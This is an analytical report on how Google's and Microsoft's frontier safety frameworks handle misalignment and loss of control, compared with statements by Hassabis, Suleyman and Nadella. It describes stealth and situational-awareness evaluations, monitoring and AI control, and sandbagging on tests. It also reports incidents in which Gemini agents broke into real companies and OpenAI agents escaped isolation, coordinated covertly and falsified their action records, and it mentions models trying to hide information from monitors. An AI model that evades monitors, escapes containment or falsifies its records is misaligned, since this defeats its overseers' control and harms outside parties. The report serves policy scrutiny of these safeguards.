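Google also dropped Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 without replacing it. Version 2.0 had promised research on models whose reasoning a monitor can no longer catch, and version 3.0 still had a threshold for them. Version 3.1 groups these models with every weaker model that has reached the tracked level. The periodic assessments should detect that monitoring has stopped working, but Google no longer has a threshold for deciding when it has.

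Google explains the ranking by saying that misalignment risks "may begin to arise" at the tracked level and may become severe once models accelerate or automate AI research. A good argument for this is that a model that does much of a laboratory's research has many chances to cause lasting damage. It could sabotage safety experiments or train its successors to share its aims, and staff who depend on its speed might check less of its work. A stealthy model that only answers customers' questions has fewer such chances.

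But AI research is only one way for a misaligned model to do severe harm, and hacking is another. Google already accepts that hacking ability can lead to severe harm, since it has a critical level for it. However, that level is in the misuse section, whose deployment rules do not apply to internal use. A model could be an expert hacker and good at evading oversight without having sped up AI research. If it broke into other systems on its own initiative while working inside Google, the danger from its misalignment would count as significant at most under the framework. The residual risk assessment could take its hacking skill into account, since assessors may consider "capabilities" among other things, but there would be no safety case on misalignment.

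This combination is not unusual. When Hassabis spoke of "early warning shots" in October 2026, he was referring mostly to hacks by AI agents acting on their own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, still found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

Google's definition of high-risk internal deployment also fits badly with its ranking. Uses need review if they could enable *severe* threat scenarios, yet the level that triggers the review is supposed to concern harm that is not severe. Google may have meant only that severe outcomes become likely enough to worry about at the higher levels. If so, it has used a scale of harm to express a difference in probability, which blurs the distinction between a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and one that could cause only moderate harm.

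Overall, the change is better described as a "promotion" in what Google has to do but a "demotion" in how seriously it rates the danger. The lower rating is the reason for every gap between these rules and those for critical levels. Google has not explained why losing significant human control over a model should count as less than severe.

### How Google's own researchers rank the risk

In April 2025, between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the company's safety framework, Google DeepMind researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025). The paper sorts the dangers of AGI into four groups: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Mistakes are harms the system causes without knowing it. Structural risks come from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault. The paper concentrates on misuse and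 misalignment.

The paper does not rank misuse or misalignment above the other. It deals throughout with harm on a scale that would significantly damage humanity, so it places both risks in the same class from the start. This matches Hassabis's statement a few months later that the two are equally important. Google also credits the paper's lead author, Rohin Shah, as one of the developers of the framework's first two versions.

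The paper proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to build a model with the right goals, through better training and through oversight in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone. They then assume this may have failed and treat the model somewhat like an employee who might be a spy, restricting its access and monitoring it constantly. Both ideas appear in version 3.1, and Google refers readers to the paper's chapter on misalignment for the safeguards it has in mind.

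The paper is weaker evidence against the new ranking than it first appears. It is about AI that matches or exceeds nearly all skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. Such a system could presumably do much AI research, so it might be at or near one of the critical levels anyway. Google could therefore agree with its researchers about AGI and still rate today's stealthy models lower. But the paper gives no reason to choose research automation as the point where misalignment becomes severe, and it covers any route by which a capable, misaligned system could do great harm.

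### How well the rules fit the words

Version 3.1 is closer to Hassabis's statements than any earlier version, but it still falls somewhat short of them.

Google's framework most closely matches its leaders' statements on AI research automation, where it sets two critical thresholds and attaches its highest security recommendations to them. The framework goes further on internal deployment than Hassabis's proposed standards body, which would review models only before release. Google also requires a review before the riskiest internal uses, although training can continue without one.

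Google's rules on misalignment are weaker than one would expect from someone who considers misuse and misalignment equally important. Biological and other mass-casualty weapons have a tracked level and a higher, critical level for the same danger at a larger scale. Misalignment also has a tracked level, but the levels above it measure something else. Equal treatment would presumably include a critical level, close to the one Google removed, for models that can undermine human control in ways Google's safeguards no longer catch.

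The framework only partly provides the tests for deception that Hassabis wants. Google's threshold depends on whether a model can evade oversight. Assessors "may" also consider whether it tends to do so, but the framework does not require a particular test for that tendency. Outside experts take part "as needed", and Google decides when they are needed. Version 3.1 also omits the sentence in version 2.0 about possibly putting development on hold.

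The largest mismatch between Hassabis's words and Google's framework came before April 2026, when Google replaced the framework's "illustrative only" section. Google had published that section two months after his July 2025 interview, and it was still in force when he warned the BBC about loss of control in February 2026. Comparing his words with the framework therefore gives noticeably different results before and after the April change.

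## What happened when Google applied its rules to Gemini

When Google released Gemini 4 in October 2026, it assessed the first model in the series for loss of control in more ways than its framework requires. It also concluded that AI was not yet significantly speeding up its own research. Six weeks later, the head of the laboratory said AI had played a large part in the recent gains. Google's strictest rules for this kind of risk depend on a threshold that lies between these two statements.

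### The tests before Gemini 4

Outsiders can judge how a company applies its framework only if it publishes the results, and Google was slow to do so at first. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", the same answer the spokesperson had given a week earlier. Google may well have done all the testing it promised in Seoul, but outsiders could not yet see the results.

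Google DeepMind's researchers did publish a detailed set of tests for misalignment that year, five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. The researchers argued that a model would need both abilities to cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They set the threshold at the level of the top 5% of people for stealth and at a basic level for situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other models they tested, including some from OpenAI, reached neither threshold.

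This was the kind of safety case that version 2.0 of the framework had called for. It relied on the models being unable to scheme, so it would no longer hold once a more capable model could. Because the researchers had written out each step, other specialists could look for weak points, and one team developed three counter-arguments.

Google tested the next models under version 3.0, which did not require it to do anything about misalignment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation as the four domains where the company thinks severe risk is most likely, and does not include misalignment. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model did better than Gemini 3 Pro on situational awareness and about as well on stealth, and stayed below the alert threshold.

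### What Google assessed in Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, six months after version 3.1 of its framework set a threshold for misalignment that carried consequences. This time the company explained its safety work on the day of the release, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and a full report appeared the same month.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter called "Loss of Control", a plainer name than the framework's "ML R&D and Misalignment". The chapter runs to at least 30 pages, compared with 42 for all three kinds of misuse and the safeguards against them. Page counts are a crude measure, but this split is much closer than the framework's ranking to Hassabis's view that misuse and loss of control matter equally.

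The chapter begins with the capability levels. Google assessed Argon against the critical levels for AI research and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, and the tracked level takes up more space. Three broader assessments follow:

- **AI research.** Google looked at how far AI had sped up or automated its own work.
- **Loss of control.** This assessment has a defined scope and a separate section on the assumptions behind its findings.
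- **Alignment.** Google examined how the model tends to behave, including "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

The framework does not require all of this. It makes studying a model's propensities optional, and Google did it anyway. An assessment that states its assumptions also gives outsiders some of what a safety case would, because they can dispute those assumptions. Google's practice is better than its rules in this respect, but it could leave these parts out of its next report without breaking the framework.

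Google also lists "AI control", which covers monitoring and prevention, among its safeguards. Its researchers proposed this approach in 2025 for models that may be misaligned.

The assessments of weapons, hacking and manipulation each have a section on independent external testing, but the assessment of the capability levels for loss of control does not. This may partly reflect the report's layout, since an earlier section covers outside testers in general. Still, outside testers would be most useful for loss of control, because the evidence there is hardest to interpret and Google's threshold leaves the most room for judgement.

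Google's weapons assessment has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", meaning whether a model recognises a test and does worse on purpose. Such misalignment matters even to a company that worries mainly about misuse, because if Argon hid its knowledge of biology, a low score on a weapons test would not show how much it could help a terrorist. The assessments of hacking and manipulation have no separate section on this, although a model could hide those abilities too.

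Google soon replaced Argon as its strongest model. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a successor with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". Long-horizon tasks are those that a model works on for a long time, often with little supervision. Google made Carbon available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The framework is awkward to apply to a model that combines hacking skill with long unsupervised work.

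### Did AI speed up Google's research?

Google's acceleration level depends on whether AI has substantially sped up the company's own AI development. Google has made several public statements relevant to this question since the summer of 2026.

In August, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a conference in Berkeley that recursive self-improvement was the main investment case for the whole industry's spending on AI. Sekhon used the term to mean a model redesigning its own architecture and developing new models by itself, in a continuing loop. Sekhon said today's technology was far from that, though companies already used models to help design parts of other models. Sekhon expected full recursive self-improvement within a few years. Oriol Vinyals, a Google DeepMind researcher, suggested 2027 or 2028, according to 鲍's Chinese-language report, *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*.

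The Argon report, released in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives some of the evidence. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

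On 29 November, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release. Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. He did not claim that the process ran on its own, and he stressed that humans would keep overseeing it.

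Both statements can be true, partly because Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" more loosely than Sekhon had. In Faisal's account, the term covers AI that helps researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next model. That is close to the partial automation Google had already described in October.

It is also possible for AI to help a great deal without making the whole process much faster. Suppose a laboratory needs 100 days to get from one model to a better one. Engineers spend 40 of those days writing and fixing code, and the other 60 go on training runs, experiments and decisions. If AI makes the engineering four times as fast, it takes 10 days instead of 40, and the total falls to 70 days. Progress is then about 1.4 times as fast. The engineers would be right to call AI a major factor, since it saved them a month. But even if the engineering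 took no time at all, the other 60 days would remain, and progress would be less than 1.7 times as fast. Version 2.0 of the framework gave a doubling as its example of substantial acceleration, so this laboratory would fall short of it. (These numbers are invented. Google has not published a breakdown of this kind.)

AI could be a major factor even without any acceleration. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep the same pace.

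Timing is a weaker explanation, because five weeks is a short time in AI development and Argon belongs to the series whose quality Kavukcuoglu was explaining. Google did release three more models after Argon, though, and AI may have contributed more to those.

The two accounts are hardest to reconcile on why Argon beat the trend. In October Google credited computing power and organisation, but in November Kavukcuoglu said AI itself had played a major part in the gains. These causes are difficult to separate in practice, because a laboratory with more computing power can run more AI agents, and those agents can help it run more experiments. The attribution still matters under the framework, because faster progress counts towards the acceleration level only if AI helped to cause it. A company that attributes its gains to computing power has therefore not reached the level, however fast it is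 moving.

Google also had different incentives when it made the two statements. Finding substantial acceleration in a safety report would bring new duties, whereas talking about self-improvement in an interview may reassure investors, who have been asking what the spending is for. Both statements could still be true, but the difference in incentives is a reason to want someone outside Google to examine the index.

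If Google concluded that AI had substantially accelerated its progress, it could continue its research but would have to meet the usual requirements for a critical level, chiefly a safety case and a review before any release or high-risk internal use.

All four Gemini 4 models were already out by the time of Kavukcuoglu's interview, so it was too late for a pre-release review to affect them. Google could still review how its own staff used the models.

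Hassabis wrote in July that the need to keep control of self-improving systems was "on the horizon". In the November interview, the head of his laboratory described an early form of self-improvement as already part of how Google builds its models.

### An outside look at AI agents inside companies

Google did let outsiders examine part of this risk. In early 2026, it took part in METR's pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside AI companies, which METR published as its Frontier Risk Report. Microsoft and Amazon did not take part.

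The pilot dealt with a "rogue" agent, one that starts acting inside a company against its developers' wishes. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who discussed METR's work on the subject, says there was reason for concern, but that the models were also "comically bad" at some parts of the process. For instance, they often tried to hide information from the AI systems monitoring them by encoding it in a form that those systems could read just as easily.

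This is reassuring about the models of early 2026, and it supports Google's reliance on monitoring. It is much less reassuring about later models, because the ones tested failed because they lacked skill, and developers are working hard to make models more skilful. Wiblin points out that companies also intend to put such models in charge of developing the next generation.

By taking part in the pilot, Google went beyond what its framework requires and beyond the pre-release checks that Hassabis has proposed. Microsoft's and Amazon's absence is weaker evidence of how seriously they take the risk, because pilots usually start with a few developers and a company can stay out for unrelated reasons. It does mean that neither has had the same outside check on its internal agents.

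### Gemini in real companies' systems

In September 2026, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that there were three companies in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). A month later, Hassabis called hacks by AI agents "early warning shots", so his warning applied to Google's own models as well as its competitors'.

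It is not clear whether Google handled the incident under its framework. The framework's main duties depend on an assessment of what a model *can* do, and a break-in does not by itself put a model over any threshold. Staff could use the incident as strong evidence in their next assessment of residual risk.

The incident also fits poorly into Google's categories. Google treats hacking as misuse in its framework, but no criminal was involved. The rules on high-risk internal deployment fit better, since a test that sets a skilled hacking model to work could presumably "enable severe threat scenarios". If Google read the rule that way, it would have to review such a test before running it. But the review depends on knowing how capable and well behaved the model is, which is what staff run the test to find out.

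Whether the incident counts as misalignment depends on what the models believed about their targets. A model that attacks a real company while believing it is part of an exercise has made a mistake, as Google's researchers use the word. If the model has good evidence that the company is real and continues anyway, it is pursuing its task in a way its developers did not intend, which is misalignment even if the model is not trying to escape.

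Google's tracked level could miss a model that mistakes a real company for a simulation, because such a model has shown too little situational awareness to reach that level. It could also miss a model that attacks openly, since that involves no stealth. The alignment assessment in the Argon report, which covers "overreach", is better suited to catching such behaviour, but the framework leaves it optional.

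Several developers had similar incidents that summer and quickly responded by locking down their test environments, according to *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Verma argues that companies' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what their models can do. Better isolation would probably have kept Gemini out of the three companies. It would help less with an agent that Google has deliberately connected to its own systems to do real work, where only monitoring can show that something has gone wrong.

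## What Mustafa Suleyman and other Microsoft leaders say about keeping AI under control

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, argues that people must always be able to limit an AI system or shut it down. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for a system much more intelligent than its makers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, began using similar language in autumn 2026, though mainly about the practical problem of running AI models inside companies.

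### Containment in *The Coming Wave*

Suleyman made this case in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book about AI and synthetic biology that he published while running the start-up Inflection AI. Its central idea is containment, by which he means that people can always "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", both before and after their release (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*). This is a demanding standard because it includes the power to act before release. A company that could withdraw a product but couldn't halt the training of the next one would not meet it.

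Containment in this sense is the power of society as a whole over a technology. It depends on technical, cultural, legal and political measures that reinforce one another, so an off switch in a data centre would be only one part of it. According to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman also wanted governments to license powerful AI systems because he feared that humans could otherwise lose control of AI.

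Suleyman told Lily Jamali in *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023) that he expected containment to be the big challenge of the next few decades, because AI and synthetic biology were improving so quickly. He said containment sounds like a "simple and reasonable idea", but authorities tried to contain the printing press and the crossbow, and both spread anyway.

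At first, Suleyman wanted containment mainly to prevent misuse. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he said his chief near-term worry was that powerful tools would spread to individuals and small groups who could use them to cause catastrophic harm. He considered misaligned, autonomous AI a legitimate concern, but perhaps a decade away and not a problem with the language models of the time.

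### Humanist superintelligence

By November 2025 Suleyman was at Microsoft and had put runaway AI at the centre of his argument. In the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he announced a new team to build superintelligence, meaning AI that goes far beyond human performance. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence would be able to keep learning, so it would probably continue to improve until it was far ahead of people at everything.
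2. Nobody knows what might emerge from such a system. Suleyman writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how people could guarantee its safety.
3. Because the system would keep changing, people would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity". Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to do the same with its own systems.
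4. Until someone finds an answer, developers should build something more limited. He calls this humanist superintelligence: "subordinate, controllable" AI that is very capable at particular problems and has "real restrictions on autonomy".

Suleyman defines containing a system as securing and controlling it, and aligning it as making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. This definition of containment is narrower than the one in his book. A developer can do much of the work to contain its own model, but no single company can provide the power over a whole technology that he described in 2023.

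Suleyman's main example of a safer system is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's medical diagnostic system, which solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while human doctors solve about 20% at most. He expects a series of specialised systems like this to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". That is plausible, since a system that only reads case notes and suggests tests has few opportunities to copy itself or break into other systems.

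But the safety in this example comes mostly from limits on what the system can access. MAI-DxO coordinates general-purpose language models, and it achieved its best result with one of OpenAI's. If engineers connected the same models to a company's email and code, the medical system's narrow purpose would offer no protection. Another of the essay's three applications, an AI companion that helps everyone "learn, act, be productive and feel supported", is hard to describe as specialised.

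Suleyman acknowledges in writing that less safe versions of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and that overcoming this would take coordination among companies and governments. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman said in the same interview that accelerating at all costs "would just be a crazy suicide mission". According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised a month later to stop work on any system that might "run away from us".

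### What a contained system may not do

Suleyman is firmest about who sets an AI system's goals. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he writes that AI systems exist to "accomplish goals set by humans", and "that is how they must remain".

He is less strict about self-improvement. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), a companion article for Project Syndicate, he rejects "simply making a system that can endlessly improve and run away with itself". He objects to open-ended improvement towards whatever purpose the system arrives at, but does not rule out all self-improvement. In the longer essay, he gives the ability to improve as a reason for permanent containment. Using AI to help design Microsoft's next model could therefore be consistent with both texts.

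Suleyman also wants limits on autonomy, but he doesn't specify them in either piece. For instance, he doesn't say how long a model may work unsupervised or which actions need a person's approval.

Microsoft became more specific on 14 September 2026, when it published a 37-page draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) for public comment. Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft bars Microsoft's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). People must also be able to interrupt and correct a model at any time, and a model may not widen its own task, according to *微软开始强调“人类控制权* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网. Microsoft also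 promises to give up some generality and autonomy rather than pursue a superintelligence that might get around its safety constraints.

### Control before alignment

In the November essay, Suleyman wanted both containment and alignment. In a later post on X, quoted in the news article *Microsoft AI CEO*, he wrote, "You can't steer something you can't control," and added that unless containment comes first, alignment is "the equivalent of asking nicely".

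A good reason for this order is that containment is easier to check. Engineers can test whether a model can reach the internet, or whether its off switch works. They have no comparable way to confirm that a model cares about people, because it may behave well only during tests. Google DeepMind's researchers also want controls that don't depend on alignment, but as a second line of defence.

Useful systems are hard to contain. A model that does real work needs access to files, tools and other computers, and each kind of access gives it another way to cause harm. Suleyman admits in his essay what seems a deeper problem, that nobody has a reassuring way to contain something that keeps getting smarter than people. If he is right, "containment first" may be a reason not to build such a system yet. Suleyman proposes something close to that, although he also hopes to build medical superintelligence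 within a few years.

The draft code doesn't solve this problem, because its rule against resisting shutdown works only if training makes the model follow it, which is a matter of alignment. By Suleyman's standard, the rule amounts to asking nicely unless Microsoft also has controls that work on a model that disobeys.

### The argument about model welfare

Since September 2026, Suleyman has used his argument in a dispute with Anthropic, another leading AI developer. He told Reuters that he shared Anthropic's focus on managing AI safely but saw risks in how it trains its Claude models on ideas about consciousness and welfare (Dastin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness*).

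Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which leaves open whether Claude has interests that matter morally. Suleyman, who thinks AI systems are not conscious, argues that a model that learns it may have rights could act as if it were entitled to freedom, and that controlling a highly intelligent system with that belief "may well be impossible". His argument would matter even if he were wrong about consciousness, because it concerns what a model learns to believe.

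Suleyman repeated the point in a podcast interview that TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) covered on 1 December. He said that telling models in training that developers will protect their welfare sets things up "to be extremely difficult to control". Asked whether Microsoft would ever take a similar approach, he answered, "Not while I'm around." Anthropic, by contrast, considers Claude's moral status uncertain and the question "live enough to warrant caution".

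Suleyman illustrates the stakes with a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 1,200 agents were simply trying to score as highly as possible on a test. Each was supposed to be sealed off from the others, but they built a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and broke out onto the internet. They also falsified records of their actions. Suleyman asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had unfairly imprisoned them.

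The attack is strong evidence that containment can fail, but much weaker evidence about welfare training, because Suleyman does not claim that the agents believed they had rights, and they escaped anyway while pursuing a test score. He may be right that such a belief would make matters worse, but that is still a conjecture about how training would generalise.

### Nadella's emergency brake

Nadella's warnings earlier in 2026 were often about economics. In June he worried that a few dominant AI systems could "hollow out entire industries" (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*). He turned to keeping AI under control in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development.

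On 13 September Nadella wrote that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and remains under human control, as Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reported. He supported "deliberate pacing", with developers slowing down when they need time for safety work, and wanted independent evaluators embedded with them. In a memo to staff the next day, he wrote that people should take as long as they need when risks rise, because otherwise they will lose their licence to operate, according to IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告* (2026). He compared this pacing to ordinary research and testing before a product launch.

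Nadella's most detailed statement is an essay of 10 October, summarised in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026). He argues that companies should treat every advanced model as an insider risk, like an employee with access to important systems. Even a model that isn't malicious could make a mistake or be taken over by an attacker, so he says companies should assume the model is already compromised and contain it from the start.

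He sets out seven principles:

1. No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work.
2. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read.
3. Companies should test whole systems continuously, including against attacks and failures.
4. Each company should decide for itself what a model can access and do.
5. Audits should not rely on the model under review.
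6. An authorised person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down in the middle of a task.
7. When a system fails or someone compromises it, the company should tell the people affected.

These controls sit outside the model, which answers the objection to Suleyman's code. If a model doesn't behave as it was trained to, a company can still cut off its access. Nadella also calls transparent reasoning "non-negotiable" but insufficient, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. That caution applies to any company that relies on reading a model's chain of thought, as Google partly does.

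Nadella's essay is mainly about companies that deploy models. He wrote less about what developers should do during training, when Suleyman's worries about self-improvement would apply. His advice also suits Microsoft's business, because customers who don't trust a model need permissions, logs and shutdown tools, and Microsoft sells the software around the model. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but it means Nadella can call for strong controls without accepting Suleyman's darker forecasts.

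### Smith, Scott and Horvitz

In *Governing AI*, a Microsoft policy paper from May 2023, the company's president, Brad Smith, wrote that AI perhaps offered "more potential for the good of humanity than any invention" before it. He also backed the company's proposal that governments require "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids. These brakes are meant to prevent loss of control, but only in a limited set of uses. Smith was also less worried than Suleyman about timing. In November 2023 he told reporters in Britain that AI more powerful than people was years away, if not many decades, though he wanted work on safety to start immediately.

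Kevin Scott signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI as Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz signed it as the company's chief scientific officer. Hassabis also signed it, but Nadella and Smith did not. The signatures don't show whether the three men had misalignment or misuse in mind.

In January 2015, Horvitz and Suleyman, then at DeepMind, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for research to make sure AI systems do what people want. The same month, Horvitz told the BBC that he did not think humans would lose control of AI, because developers would be proactive about how they used it. He was more confident then than Suleyman has been since 2025, but his view may have changed.

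Suleyman is wary of describing the danger as extinction. When Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, asked about an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity, Suleyman called it "not really a helpful frame". He preferred to say that "we don't want to create something that we can't control". Like Hassabis and Pichai, he gives no probability of his own.

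### Does Suleyman speak for Microsoft?

Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run consumer AI, including the Copilot assistant. At the time, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI limited what he could build, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) explain in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*. In November 2025 he also began leading the superintelligence team. After a reorganisation of Copilot in 2026, he turned to models, and Herrera describes him as leading Microsoft's AI model development.

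Suleyman's statements are more relevant to the framework now than they were in 2024, because he now oversees the development of models that Microsoft may have to apply it to. At the company's Build conference in 2026, he announced seven of these models, including its first reasoning model, and called putting humanity first the "core philosophy" of its superintelligence work, according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* (2026).

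However, Microsoft says its management of responsible AI starts with Nadella and passes down through the senior leadership, with oversight from a board committee. Suleyman's code also covers only in-house models, while Microsoft's customers use other developers' models too. His statements are therefore best read as the policy of the part of Microsoft that builds models, and as company policy where Nadella has taken the same position. Since September 2026 the two have agreed on human control, the ability to shut models down and more outside testing. Nadella has not publicly committed Microsoft to Suleyman's preference for specialised systems.

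### What to look for in Microsoft's framework

Microsoft published its current framework in February 2026. It is fair to compare it with Suleyman's essay of three months earlier, but the draft code and Nadella's essay came too late to influence it. They bear on what the next version should contain. Together, the statements suggest looking for:

- loss of control as a danger in its own right, with a threshold that a test could show a model to have crossed
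- limits on autonomy and on open-ended self-improvement, though not a ban on using AI in AI research
- safeguards that would still work if the model did not cooperate, including a way to pause it
- rules that apply during development and internal deployment as well as at release
- a role for testers from outside the company

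## Microsoft's framework names loss of control but sets no threshold for it

Since February 2026, Microsoft has listed loss of control among the dangers it tracks, but it has not said what a model would have to do to count as dangerous in this way. Staff therefore can't rate a model for this risk, and most of the framework's safeguards depend on a rating. The closest working rule covers advanced autonomy, or how much a model can do unaided.

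### What changed between the two versions

In February 2025, Microsoft tracked three capabilities: help with CBRN weapons, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy, meaning the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research. A year later, it added loss of control and harmful manipulation, the latter meaning the ability to distort people's behaviour or beliefs at scale.

Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's capacity to weaken people's control over it through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms", to the point where the model "can no longer be reliably directed, modified, or shut down". This is a good definition because it covers most of what worries Suleyman, including deception and, presumably under "self-reinforcing", self-improvement. But it applies only to a model "when deployed", and Microsoft doesn't say whether that includes models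 used inside the company.

The appendix has a table of four risk levels for each of the three original capabilities, but only a short note on loss of control. In it, Microsoft writes that it is "studying and progressing methods" for dealing with the risk, and researching how to test for it before deployment and how much of it to accept. The note on manipulation is nearly identical, but it also includes a rule already in force that forbids customers to use Microsoft's generative AI services to manipulate people. Microsoft has no interim rule for loss of control.

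The main text reads as if the missing levels existed. In it, Microsoft says it checks its most advanced models for signs of all five capabilities and rates the risk from each as low, medium, high or critical. It refers readers to the appendix for details.

Because Microsoft keeps longer-term dangers off its list, it can't easily defend the gap by saying that this one is distant. (The change log links the addition to new laws, so Microsoft's own forecast may not have changed much.)

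The revision also changed several other rules that affect this risk:

| Provision | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those Microsoft builds for, or expects to have, frontier capabilities, and any pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that count as frontier models under the relevant laws, and heavily fine-tuned ones |
| "Frontier capabilities" | Defined as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one general field, or better performance than the frontier in most of them | Used without a definition |
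| Repeating the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change to a deployed model's risk profile |
| Monitoring the chain of thought | Used "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| Outside testers | Involved "as appropriate" | Engaged in ways that suit the model's risk, with experts independent of the development team deciding whom to involve |
| Discussing improvements to the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

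Oddly, Microsoft removed the mention of chain-of-thought monitoring in the same revision that added deceptive models to the list. It was the only safeguard in the 2025 version that could show what a model was planning. That version mentioned it only as an example, so Microsoft may still do it.

Some changes made the rules stricter. Microsoft now also screens models after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to reason, use tools and follow instructions. It has tightened its rule on outside testers too, which fits Nadella's later call for independent evaluators.

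### How a model gets its rating

Microsoft takes a model through roughly these steps:

1. **Screening.** Staff run general benchmarks as "leading indicators" of danger. These cover general reasoning, science and mathematics, long documents, spatial understanding, software engineering, and autonomy with planning and tool use. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, because an easier one could not show much further improvement.
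2. **Deeper assessment.** A model with frontier capabilities gets tests for the tracked dangers. Staff try to bring out its full ability, and they may also consider factors outside the model, such as how much existing tools already help an attacker.
3. **Rating.** Using the appendix, they rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each tracked capability.
4. **Safeguards.** A model at "low" or "medium" can go ahead under Microsoft's ordinary AI rules. One at "high" or "critical" needs further review and stronger protection.
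5. **New rating.** Staff test the model again with the safeguards in place. It has to come out at "low" or "medium" before they can recommend deployment to the Executive Officers who make the final decision.

Microsoft's process stops covering loss of control at the third step. Suppose testers find that a model switched off a log during a coding exercise and then denied it. If the finding were about weapons, they could look up the risk level. For example, a model that meaningfully helps someone with a science degree build a known weapon is "high" and needs safeguards before deployment. But no table covers switching off a log, so the testers have no level to assign. They can report what they saw, and a careful manager might hold the model back, but nothing in the last two steps requires it. Microsoft's general promise to pause over a risk it can't mitigate might still apply, but someone would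 first have to decide, without any criteria, that the risk was too high.

The first two steps also do little to detect loss of control. None of the screening fields measures whether a model deceives people, although "autonomy, planning, and tool use" measures skills a model would need to escape. Microsoft intends to replace these benchmarks with more direct tests, including tests for loss of control, as the science matures.

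Even if a model could get a "high" rating for loss of control, Microsoft's standard safeguards would not suit the problem well. Microsoft's examples are training the model to refuse harmful requests, telling customers about its limits, monitoring for abuse, and releasing it first to trusted users. These mostly address risks from how people use the model. Microsoft introduces the framework as a way to track capabilities that "could be misused", a phrase it kept from the first version.

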